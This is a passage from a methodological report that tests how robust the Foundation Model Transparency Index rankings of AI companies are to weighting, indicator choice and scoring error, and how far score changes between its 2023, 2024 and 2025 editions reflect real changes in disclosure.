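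W = b ÷ (a + b)

In 2023, Meta led Hugging Face by 54 points to 53. Hugging Face earned 21 of the 32 upstream points and Meta earned 14, so *a* is 0.219. Meta earned 40 of the other 68 points and Hugging Face earned 32, so *b* is 0.118. The two companies would tie if upstream counted for 0.118 ÷ 0.337, or 35 percent, of the total score, and it already counted for 32 percent. If the team had written five more upstream questions and both companies had earned the same share of points on them as on the existing upstream questions, Hugging Face would have come first.

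Averaging scores across 13 large subdomains is another reasonable change, and it has the opposite effect. Bommasani and colleagues also publish this average, and Meta leads on it by 57 percent to 52. A designer who tried only this alternative would conclude that Meta's lead was safe.

The same formula shows which of the 2025 results are close. The 30 indicators on building models carry 30 percent of the weight. If they carried 36 percent, DeepSeek would overtake OpenAI, and at 38 percent Meta would overtake OpenAI too. DeepSeek would pass Anthropic only at 59 percent. A designer could easily defend a weight of 36 percent, but 59 percent would change the kind of index it is, because more than half the score would depend on how developers build their models.

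### Leaving out indicators

Another common test drops one indicator at a time and recomputes the ranking. It is a weak test for the FMTI because each indicator is worth one point, so dropping one can change the gap between two companies by at most one point. In 2025, dropping a single indicator could not reverse the order of any two companies that were not already tied. At most, it could tie DeepSeek and Meta, if the dropped indicator was one of the 15 that DeepSeek earned and Meta did not.

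The top position was just as fragile in 2023. Meta earned 14 indicators that Hugging Face did not, and Hugging Face earned 13 that Meta did not. Dropping any one of Meta's 14 would have tied the two companies for first place, and dropping any two would have put Hugging Face ahead.

Leaving out a whole subdomain is a better test, because designers argue about whether a subject belongs in an index. The table shows the effect of leaving each of the 15 large subdomains out of the 2025 total. The tie between Midjourney and xAI is not counted.

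| Subdomain left out | Change in the order |
|---|---|
| Compute | AI21 Labs passes Writer, and Meta passes DeepSeek |
| Post-deployment monitoring | DeepSeek passes OpenAI |
| Downstream mitigations | DeepSeek passes OpenAI |
| Model mitigations | OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta tie |
| Data acquisition | Google and Amazon tie |
| Impact | Google and Amazon tie |
| Release | DeepSeek and Meta tie |
| Acceptable use policy | DeepSeek and Meta tie |
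| Any of the other seven | None |

IBM stays first and Anthropic stays fourth in every case, but second place depends on whether compute is included. Writer leads AI21 Labs by six points overall, having earned all nine compute points to AI21's two. Without compute, AI21 leads by 64 to 63.

### Drawing random weights

The designer can also draw thousands of random sets of weights and count how often each company comes out ahead. If two companies are scored 0 or 1 on each indicator, the designer can work out the result without a simulation, because only the indicators on which they differ affect the comparison. For example, Google leads Amazon whenever the ten indicators that only Google earned have a greater total weight than the eight that only Amazon earned.

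The result depends on how much the weights can vary. In the table, "moderate" means that each indicator is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 points. "Any" means that every possible division of the total weight among the 100 indicators is equally likely, so some indicators count several times as much as others. The last column combines the moderate weights with the typical scoring error estimated earlier, which is about 2.3 points for the gap between two companies' scores.

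| Published order | Indicators only the leader earned | Indicators only the other earned | Leader ahead, moderate weights | Leader ahead, any weights | Leader ahead, moderate weights and scoring error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic over Google | 14 | 9 | over 99% | 86% | 97% |
| Google over Amazon | 10 | 8 | 95% | 69% | 78% |
| Amazon over OpenAI | 13 | 9 | over 99% | 81% | 93% |
| OpenAI over DeepSeek | 25 | 22 | 94% | 67% | 84% |
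| DeepSeek over Meta | 15 | 14 | 74% | 57% | 64% |

OpenAI leads DeepSeek by three points and Google leads Amazon by two, yet Google's lead is slightly less likely to reverse when the weights change. OpenAI and DeepSeek differ on 47 indicators, while Google and Amazon differ on 18, and a change in weights has more ways to alter a gap when two companies differ on more indicators. The size of a lead is therefore a poor guide to whether it will hold under other weights. For all five pairs, scoring error is more likely to reverse the order than a moderate change in weights.

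Drawing a separate weight for each indicator can also make a ranking look too robust, because high weights on some indicators cancel out low weights on others. For example, DeepSeek is well ahead of Anthropic on how companies build their models, but it overtakes Anthropic overall in only about 2 percent of draws, even when any weights are allowed. Designers disagree about how much whole subjects matter, and to test for this they should draw one weight for each subdomain and apply it to all the indicators in that subdomain.

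### Varying all the choices together

Testing choices one at a time misses effects that appear only when two choices change together. In the full method, the team would therefore recompute the ranking for every combination of options, or for a large random sample if there are too many. Four choices with three options each give 81 rankings. For each company, the team would then report the median rank and the range that covers, say, 90 percent of the results.

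Some comparisons can be settled without simulation. In each of the three 2025 domains, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all scored at least as high as the ten companies ranked below them. They would therefore stay in the top three under any set of domain weights, or if the domain scores were combined with a geometric mean. The order of Google and OpenAI is less secure, because Google scored higher upstream and OpenAI scored higher downstream.

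To find out which choice matters most, statisticians divide up the variation in a company's rank. For each choice, they calculate:

share due to a choice = variance of the average rank under each option ÷ variance of the rank across all combinations

Anthropic's rank is a small example, with two choices and two options for each:

| | Each indicator counts equally | Each subdomain counts equally |
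|---|---|---|
| 89 indicators | 4 | 4 |
| 30 indicators | 8 | 7 |

Anthropic's four ranks average 5.75, with a variance of 3.19. Its average rank is 4 with the longer list of indicators and 7.5 with the shorter one. These two averages have a variance of 3.06, so the choice of indicators accounts for 96 percent of the variation. The averages for the two weighting schemes are 6 and 5.5, with a variance of 0.06, so weighting accounts for 2 percent. The remaining 2 percent comes from the interaction between the two choices, since equal subdomain weights improve Anthropic's rank only with the shorter list.

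These shares depend on the alternatives the designer includes. The list of 30 indicators is extreme, and a milder list would have given the choice of indicators a smaller share. A designer can make almost any ranking look fragile by adding absurd alternatives, or robust by leaving out those that reflect the strongest objections. The designer should write down the alternatives before seeing the scores and include any that outside reviewers proposed. For the FMTI, the alternatives should include giving half a point for partial answers, rounding such answers down instead of up, and scoring only what companies had published before the response round.

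### Why a high rank correlation can mislead

Teams often summarize these tests with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. With no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here *d* is the number of places each company moves and *n* is the number of companies. The correlation with the published 2025 ranking is 0.99 for the 15-subdomain ranking and 0.73 for the ranking based on the 30 indicators on building models. Both correlations allow for ties.

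Spearman's rank correlation can stay high even when one country's rank changes a lot, because its denominator, *n*(*n*² − 1), grows very quickly with the number of items ranked. In an index of 135 countries, one country could fall 63 places while the 63 below it each moved up one, and the correlation would still be 0.99. The measure is more sensitive with only thirteen companies, where a similar fall of four places lowers it to about 0.95.

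The correlation also gives every rank the same importance. A swap between 1st and 2nd lowers it as much as a swap between 11th and 12th, even though the swap at the top changes which company leads the index. A team that reports a correlation should therefore also report which company moved the most, how far it moved, and the range of ranks for each company.

### How other indices fared

Rost (2026), in *The Sentience Readiness Index*, scored 31 jurisdictions on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems could have feelings. Language models proposed the scores and experts reviewed them. Rost then tested other weights for the six categories, and a geometric mean:

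| Change | Rank correlation with the published order |
|---|---|
| Moving the two largest weights by 5 percentage points | Above 0.99 |
| Equal weights | 0.995 |
| 30 percent each for two categories and 10 percent for the others | 0.957 |
| Geometric mean | 0.982 |

The top two and bottom two jurisdictions never moved. With the most uneven weights, the correlation was 0.957, but ten of the 31 jurisdictions changed tier, the broad band of preparedness that the index assigns to each. With the geometric mean, jurisdictions moved by an average of only 1.13 places, but Italy fell from 24th to 29th.

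Rost attributes Italy's fall to a score of 5 for professional readiness against 55 for research. The published table gives 10 and 40 instead, and Italy's total is consistent with those figures. Italy's two scores of 5 are for institutional engagement and public discourse, and a geometric mean penalizes both. Only 2.85 points also separated Italy from Nigeria in 29th place, so a small loss was enough to move it down five places.

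Rescoring the jurisdictions changed the results much more than changing the weights did. For the 15 jurisdictions that the models scored at least three times, the standard deviation between runs averaged 4.39 points. The Netherlands' scores ranged from 30.4 to 50.3, which would place it anywhere from 19th to first if the other jurisdictions kept their published scores. Rost advises readers to rely on the tiers and to treat ranks within them as approximate. The correlation above 0.95 between weighting schemes did not reveal this problem, because every scheme started from the same scores.

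The audit of the *Global Index on Responsible AI* is more thorough. Adeleke and colleagues report 47 rankings of 135 countries. They produced 42 of these by combining seven ways of putting the indicators on a common scale, three sets of weights and two kinds of mean. The other five are based only on the countries' ranks on the indicators or pillars, not on how far apart their scores were. An audit of the FMTI would not need to vary the scaling method, because all the FMTI's indicators are already scored 0 or 1.

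Norway ranked first and South Sudan last throughout the published ranges, while the ranks of countries in the middle varied more. The ranges span an average of 5.6 places for the top ten countries, 9.2 for the middle ten and 2.8 for the bottom ten (calculated from the published table). Countries at the very top or bottom tend to have high or low scores on most indicators, so the weights affect their ranks less. Those in the middle often have a mix of high and low scores, and their totals are close together.

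Some countries' ranges are much wider. China ranks 42nd, near the best end of its range of 40 to 72, and South Africa ranks 77th, near the worst end of its range of 48 to 79. The index's choices therefore place China higher than most of the alternatives would, and South Africa lower. Neither an average over all countries nor a range given without the published rank would show this.

Even these ranges leave out part of the uncertainty, because they exclude the geometric means, which moved countries the most. They use only the 15 rankings made with arithmetic means and simple rescaling, and drop each country's highest and lowest rank. The ranges are supposed to show what happens when a designer chooses differently, so they should include the geometric means. Adeleke and colleagues exclude them, again because of the many zeros, and also because the remaining methods are closer to how the index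 actually works.

They also dropped one indicator at a time. Removing the most influential one, the share of electricity from low-carbon sources, moved countries a combined 34 places, or an average of a quarter of a place each. As with the FMTI, dropping single indicators affected the ranking little, while changing the weights or the type of mean affected it a good deal more.

### Comparing the FMTI with another index

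All the tests so far reuse one team's scores. Comparing the ranking with another team's index also brings in different questions, evidence and scorers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) came out in December 2025, the same month as the latest FMTI, and seven of its eight companies are also in the FMTI. A newer edition came out in July 2026, but the December one is closer in time to the FMTI scores.

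The last column of the table shows each company's points on the 17 FMTI indicators that deal most directly with safety, in the subdomains on risks, model mitigations and post-deployment monitoring. Ranks among the seven companies are in brackets.

| Company | AI Safety Index score | FMTI total | FMTI points on 17 safety indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (1) | 46 (1) | 11 (2) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (2) | 35 (3) | 12 (1) |
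| Google | 2.08 (3) | 41 (2) | 6 (3) |
| xAI | 1.17 (4) | 14 (7) | 0 (6=) |
| Meta | 1.10 (5) | 31 (5) | 3 (4) |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (6) | 32 (4) | 2 (5) |
| Alibaba | 0.98 (7) | 26 (6) | 0 (6=) |

The rank correlation between the two indices is 0.71. Anthropic ranks first in both, and xAI accounts for most of the difference between the rankings. The correlation among the other six companies is 0.89.

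Much of the remaining disagreement between the two indices arises because they cover different subjects. In the AI Safety Index, experts grade companies in six domains, only one of which is information sharing. The others include risk assessment, current harms and governance, so a company can gain or lose marks for what it does as well as for what it publishes. The FMTI gives a large share of its points to data and compute, where Google earned 5 and OpenAI earned 1. On the 17 safety indicators, OpenAI earned 12 and Google earned 6, which matches their order in the AI Safety Index. Using only those indicators also puts Meta ahead of DeepSeek, as in the AI Safety Index, and raises the correlation between the indices for the six companies to 0.94.

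xAI earned none of the 17 points, so subject matter does not explain its position. It ranks fourth in the AI Safety Index, but only 0.19 points ahead of Alibaba in last place, on a scale where an A is worth about 4. Even so, the two indices clearly differ in how they rate xAI's disclosure. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI a C for information sharing, the same grade as Google, while the FMTI put xAI 27 points behind Google.

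Timing may explain part of this, as it may for xAI's much higher score in the *AI Transparency Atlas*. To separate timing from design, someone could score the documents for xAI's newer models against the FMTI's 2025 rules. If xAI still got about 14 points, the difference would come from the indices' questions and scoring methods.

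## Comparing scores from one edition to the next

The FMTI's average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Taken at face value, these scores mean that AI companies became much more open within seven months and then lost most of the gain. Stanford HAI called the 2025 average "a significant decline from last year".

Wan and colleagues point out that the indicators, the companies, the flagship models and the way of gathering evidence all changed between editions, and that each change may have contributed to the fall in scores.

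| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | All 100 unchanged | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Companies | 8 stayed, 2 left, 6 joined | 9 stayed, 5 left, 4 joined |
| Returning companies with the same flagship | 3 of 8 | 0 of 9 |
| Evidence | From team searches to company reports | From company reports to a mixture |
| Change in the average | +21 | −17 |

The next table follows the nine companies that the team scored in both 2024 and 2025. (Calculations in this section without a named source are original to this report and use the published scores.)

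| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Flagship in 2024 | Flagship in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Jurassic-2 | Jamba 1.6 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Titan Text Express | Nova Premier |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Claude 3 | Claude 4 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 2.5 |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Granite | Granite 3.3 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Llama 2 | Llama 4 |
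| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Mistral 7B | Mistral Medium 3 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | GPT-4 | o3 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Palmyra-X | Palmyra X5 |

### The rise in 2024

The indicators and thresholds stayed the same in 2024, so they can't explain the rise. The mix of companies explains little of it, because the eight companies in both editions gained 19 points on average and all eight improved. Stanford CRFM (2024) also reports that the top score rose by 31 points and the bottom score by 21. This is weaker evidence, because different developers had the top and bottom scores in each edition. The lowest scorer in 2024, Adept, was new to the index.

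New flagship models don't explain the average rise either. AI21 Labs, Meta and OpenAI kept their 2023 flagships and gained 50, 6 and 1 points, an average of 19. The five companies with new flagships gained an average of 18.8. One of those five, Hugging Face, is a doubtful match because its gain of 32 points compares BLOOMZ with StarCoder, models built by two different research collaborations.

A company can still lose points on particular subjects when it changes its flagship. Bommasani and colleagues break down the 2024 changes for 13 large subjects and show six declines, two each for Anthropic, Google and Stability AI, all of which had changed flagships. The three companies that kept theirs did not lose points on any of the 13 subjects.

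Scores rose mainly because the 2024 edition had companies write their own reports for the first time. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without that information, the 2024 average would have been about 44. If it helped the eight returning companies as much as the others, it accounts for about three-quarters of their gain. The rest came from information that was already public before the 2024 process began. Companies may have published it after the 2023 cut-off, or the team may have missed it the first time.

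AI21's score suggests that the team did miss some public information in 2023. About half of the company's 75 points in 2024 came from new information, so about 37 came from information that was already public, a dozen more than the same model's total score in 2023. AI21 was also one of the two companies that contested none of their scores in 2023, so any mistaken zeros would have stayed in its total. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote a report about the same model it was scored on in 2023, GPT-4, and gained a single point, so the 2023 search had probably missed little about that model.

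The new disclosures benefited the public. Six companies revealed their training compute for the first time, and the average score for compute rose from 17 to 51 percent. But the rise doesn't show that companies had become more willing to disclose. In 2023 they could earn points only for published information, and some might have supplied the same facts then if the team had asked.

Despite the rise, Bommasani and colleagues write in the same paper that transparency had been declining for several years and was unlikely to recover soon.

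### The fall in 2025

Most of the 17-point fall came from the change of companies:

| Source of the change | Effect on the average |
|---|---|
| The nine returning companies scored lower | −6.1 |
| Five companies left, with an average score of 63 in 2024 | −2.6 |
| Four companies joined, with an average score of 21.5 in 2025 | −8.5 |
| **Total** | **−17.2** |

The developers no longer scored in 2025 included BigCode, whose StarCoder had the top score of 2024 with 85 points. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were added. Including them gave a fuller picture of the industry in 2025, but it doesn't show whether any company had become more secretive. If the team had scored them in 2024, that year's average would probably have been lower too.

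Even the fall of 6.1 points among the returning companies is hard to interpret, because two of them, Anthropic and Mistral, had stopped writing their own reports. Leaving them out changes the result again:

| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| Nine companies in both editions | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
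| Seven that wrote reports both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

The average fall of 1.9 points across seven companies is about as large as scoring error alone could produce. It also depends heavily on IBM, whose score rose by 31 points while the other six fell by an average of 7.3. The median change is a loss of 6 points for both the seven and the nine, so the typical returning company scored lower.

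But those companies were also answering different questions. The average score for capabilities fell from 89 percent in 2024 to 40 percent in 2025, although twelve of the thirteen companies still published capability tests. The score fell largely because the team had made the rules stricter and added the question on train-test overlap, which no company satisfied.

The new list made some points harder to earn, but the team also relaxed some rules and gave companies example answers to follow. Nobody has measured whether the new list is harder overall, so there is no sound way to correct the 2025 scores for any change in difficulty.

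### Real and apparent losses

Individual disclosures are better evidence than totals. A lost point reflects a real decline if the company's old answer would still earn the point under the new rule and the company now says less about a comparable model. Wan and colleagues give several examples that can be tested in this way:

| Company | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 | Likely reason for the loss |
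|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Training data of 1.2 trillion tokens | Nothing | Less disclosure |
| AI21 Labs | Training compute, energy use and carbon emissions | None of these figures | Less disclosure |
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure as its compute provider | Nothing | Less disclosure |
| Meta | The kinds of harmful request that it trained Llama 2 to handle | Nothing similar for Llama 4 | Less disclosure |
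| Amazon | How it numbers new versions and gives customers time to switch | Only that each model has a "lifecycle stage" | Less disclosure, and a broader rule |
| Mistral | The model's weights | A model with closed weights | A different flagship |

AI21 is the clearest case. In 2024 it reported 6.00 × 10²³ operations of compute and 570 to 760 megawatt-hours of energy use for Jurassic-2. In 2025 it gave neither figure for Jamba 1.6, although the questions about compute had changed less than most. Its compute score rose from zero in 2023 to six out of seven in 2024, then fell to two out of nine in 2025. But AI21 made Jamba's weights public, which it had not done for Jurassic-2, so it did not become more closed in every respect.

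OpenAI's loss is just as clear but matters less, because a cloud provider's name reveals little about a model. Another of its losses is harder to classify. In the GPT-4 documentation, OpenAI explained how reviewers and automated systems catch people who break its usage rules, while the o3 documentation has only a short remark about refusing some image requests. The older description may still be accurate, though, because enforcement is a company-wide practice, whereas a training data figure applies only to the model it describes.

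Amazon lost its point partly because its transparency declined. It acknowledged in 2025 that it does not publish a versioning protocol for its Nova models. But the 2025 indicator also covers how a company retires old models, which had been a separate question, so Amazon's 2024 answer might have failed the new rule too.

Mistral lost the point for open weights because its flagship had changed from Mistral 7B to Mistral Medium 3, although it was still releasing the weights of other models in 2025, such as Mistral Small 3.1. In 2024 Mistral chose its own flagship, and picked Mistral 7B even though it had already released a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B. In 2025 the index team chose the flagship, so Mistral could no longer pick its best-documented model.

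The open-weights point is only one of the 37 that Mistral lost. Another 15 were for upstream disclosures, where it now scores zero. Mistral may have lost some of those through the change of flagship too, because companies often document an open model more fully than a commercial one. The missing company report and the new questions could also have contributed, and no one can separate these causes using the published scores.

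### Ways to get a cleaner trend

The simplest method is to keep a core of indicators unchanged and calculate the trend from those alone. The FMTI has nine such indicators. Wan and colleagues use them to find examples of lost disclosures but don't publish their total score. Stanford HAI keeps the indicator scores in a public repository, so an outsider could calculate it.

Nine indicators are enough for a rough average but too few to track changes at one company. At the agreement rates of 2024 and 2025, a company would have to gain or lose at least two of the nine points, or 22 percent of its core score, before the change clearly exceeded scoring error. With a core of 30 indicators, it would have to gain or lose three points, or 10 percent. The team should choose the core before scoring begins and keep its questions and scoring notes unchanged between editions. It should also avoid indicators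 that every company already satisfies, such as publishing terms of use, because scores on them can't improve.

The 2024 reports are public, so scorers could apply the 2025 rules to them. This would be fair only for the 45 indicators that have a predecessor, or 405 answers across nine companies, since nobody asked companies the other 55 questions in 2024. Even then, companies wrote those answers for looser rules and may have left out details they would have given if asked. That would bias the rescored 2024 results downward and make any decline since then look too small.

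**One year under both lists.** The team can also score the latest edition twice, once with each list. The change in the published average then splits into two parts:

change in disclosure = new year, old list − old year, old list

effect of the new list = new year, new list − new year, old list

Suppose an index averages 55 in its first year. In the second year, the same companies average 52 on the old list of indicators and 44 on the new one. The published average falls by 11 points, of which 3 come from less disclosure and 8 from the new list.

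If companies have answered only the new questions, this method has the opposite bias and makes the decline look too large, because their answers will leave out things that the old list required. A team that used both methods could expect the true change to lie between the two results. Asking companies both sets of questions would remove the bias, but for the FMTI in 2025 it would have meant 191 questions per company. The team could instead ask only five companies the 91 extra questions, which would add 455 scores to the usual 1,300. It should use the result to adjust only the average, since a new list can raise one company's score and lower another's.

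Every edition should report the average for returning companies beside the overall average, and say which of those companies wrote their own reports in both years. Wan and colleagues chart the individual scores of the nine returning companies, but Bommasani and colleagues' summary on the index's website leads with the 17-point fall in the overall mean. The average for returning companies can overstate the transparency of the industry as a whole, because companies that expect a low score may drop out.

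The team could measure the effect of flagship choice by scoring two models from each of a few companies in the same year, perhaps one open and one closed model from Mistral. The extra work would be modest because many answers, such as those on whistleblower protection, would be the same for both models. The team could also publish a separate trend for these company-wide indicators, which a new flagship should hardly affect.

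Other indices have faced the same problem. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Human Development Index, which changed several times in the 1990s and 2000s, largely in response to academic criticism, and is still widely trusted. In 2010 the UN Development Programme replaced literacy with years of schooling and began combining the index's parts with a geometric mean. It warns readers not to compare a country's score with one from an earlier report, and it publishes a separate table that recalculates past years' scores with the current method.

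When the UN changes the formula for its Human Development Index, it can recalculate old scores because data such as a country's life expectancy in 1990 are still on record. A team running a transparency index can't find out how a company would have answered a question that nobody asked at the time. But if the team saves every report and web page it scores, later teams can at least apply new rules to the old documents.

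### How confident to be about the trend

The public almost certainly knew more about these companies after the 2024 edition than before it. The questions were the same, all eight returning companies improved, and the published reports identify the new information.

Companies' scores also clearly moved apart in 2025. IBM led Meta by 4 points in 2024 and by 64 in 2025. Each year, both companies wrote their own reports and answered the same questions, so a harder list would have lowered both scores. The new questions may have suited IBM better, but they would have to favor it very heavily to widen the gap by 60 points.

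The evidence for a general decline in disclosure in 2025 is weaker. Seven of the nine returning companies scored lower, but if each had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least seven would have fallen about 9 percent of the time. Amazon's drop of 2 points is within scoring error, and the drops of 5 points for Anthropic and 6 for Google are close to the limit of that error. The documented losses at AI21, OpenAI and Meta make some decline likely. Its size is unknown, but 17 points is almost certainly too high an estimate for the companies that the team scored in both years.

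Cooperation with the index fell, and the decline doesn't depend on how the team worded its questions. Bommasani and colleagues report that 74 percent of the companies they contacted submitted reports in 2024 and only 30 percent in 2025. Part of the drop comes from the team inviting more companies. But Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI all wrote reports in 2024 and didn't when the team asked again. Anthropic still discussed its draft with the team at length, so a missing report doesn't always mean a company has withdrawn.

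The totals do not show whether companies disclose more now than they did in 2023. The six companies in all three editions averaged 35.8, then 53.8, then 43.0. The last average is higher than the first, but by 2025 most of the questions had changed and companies could earn points with new information.

The next edition could give a clearer answer if the team keeps the 2025 list of indicators. European law now requires developers to publish summaries of their training data but does not require them to disclose their training compute. If returning companies' scores for data rise while their scores for compute stay flat, the law is the most likely cause. If both rise, companies may have become more open in general.
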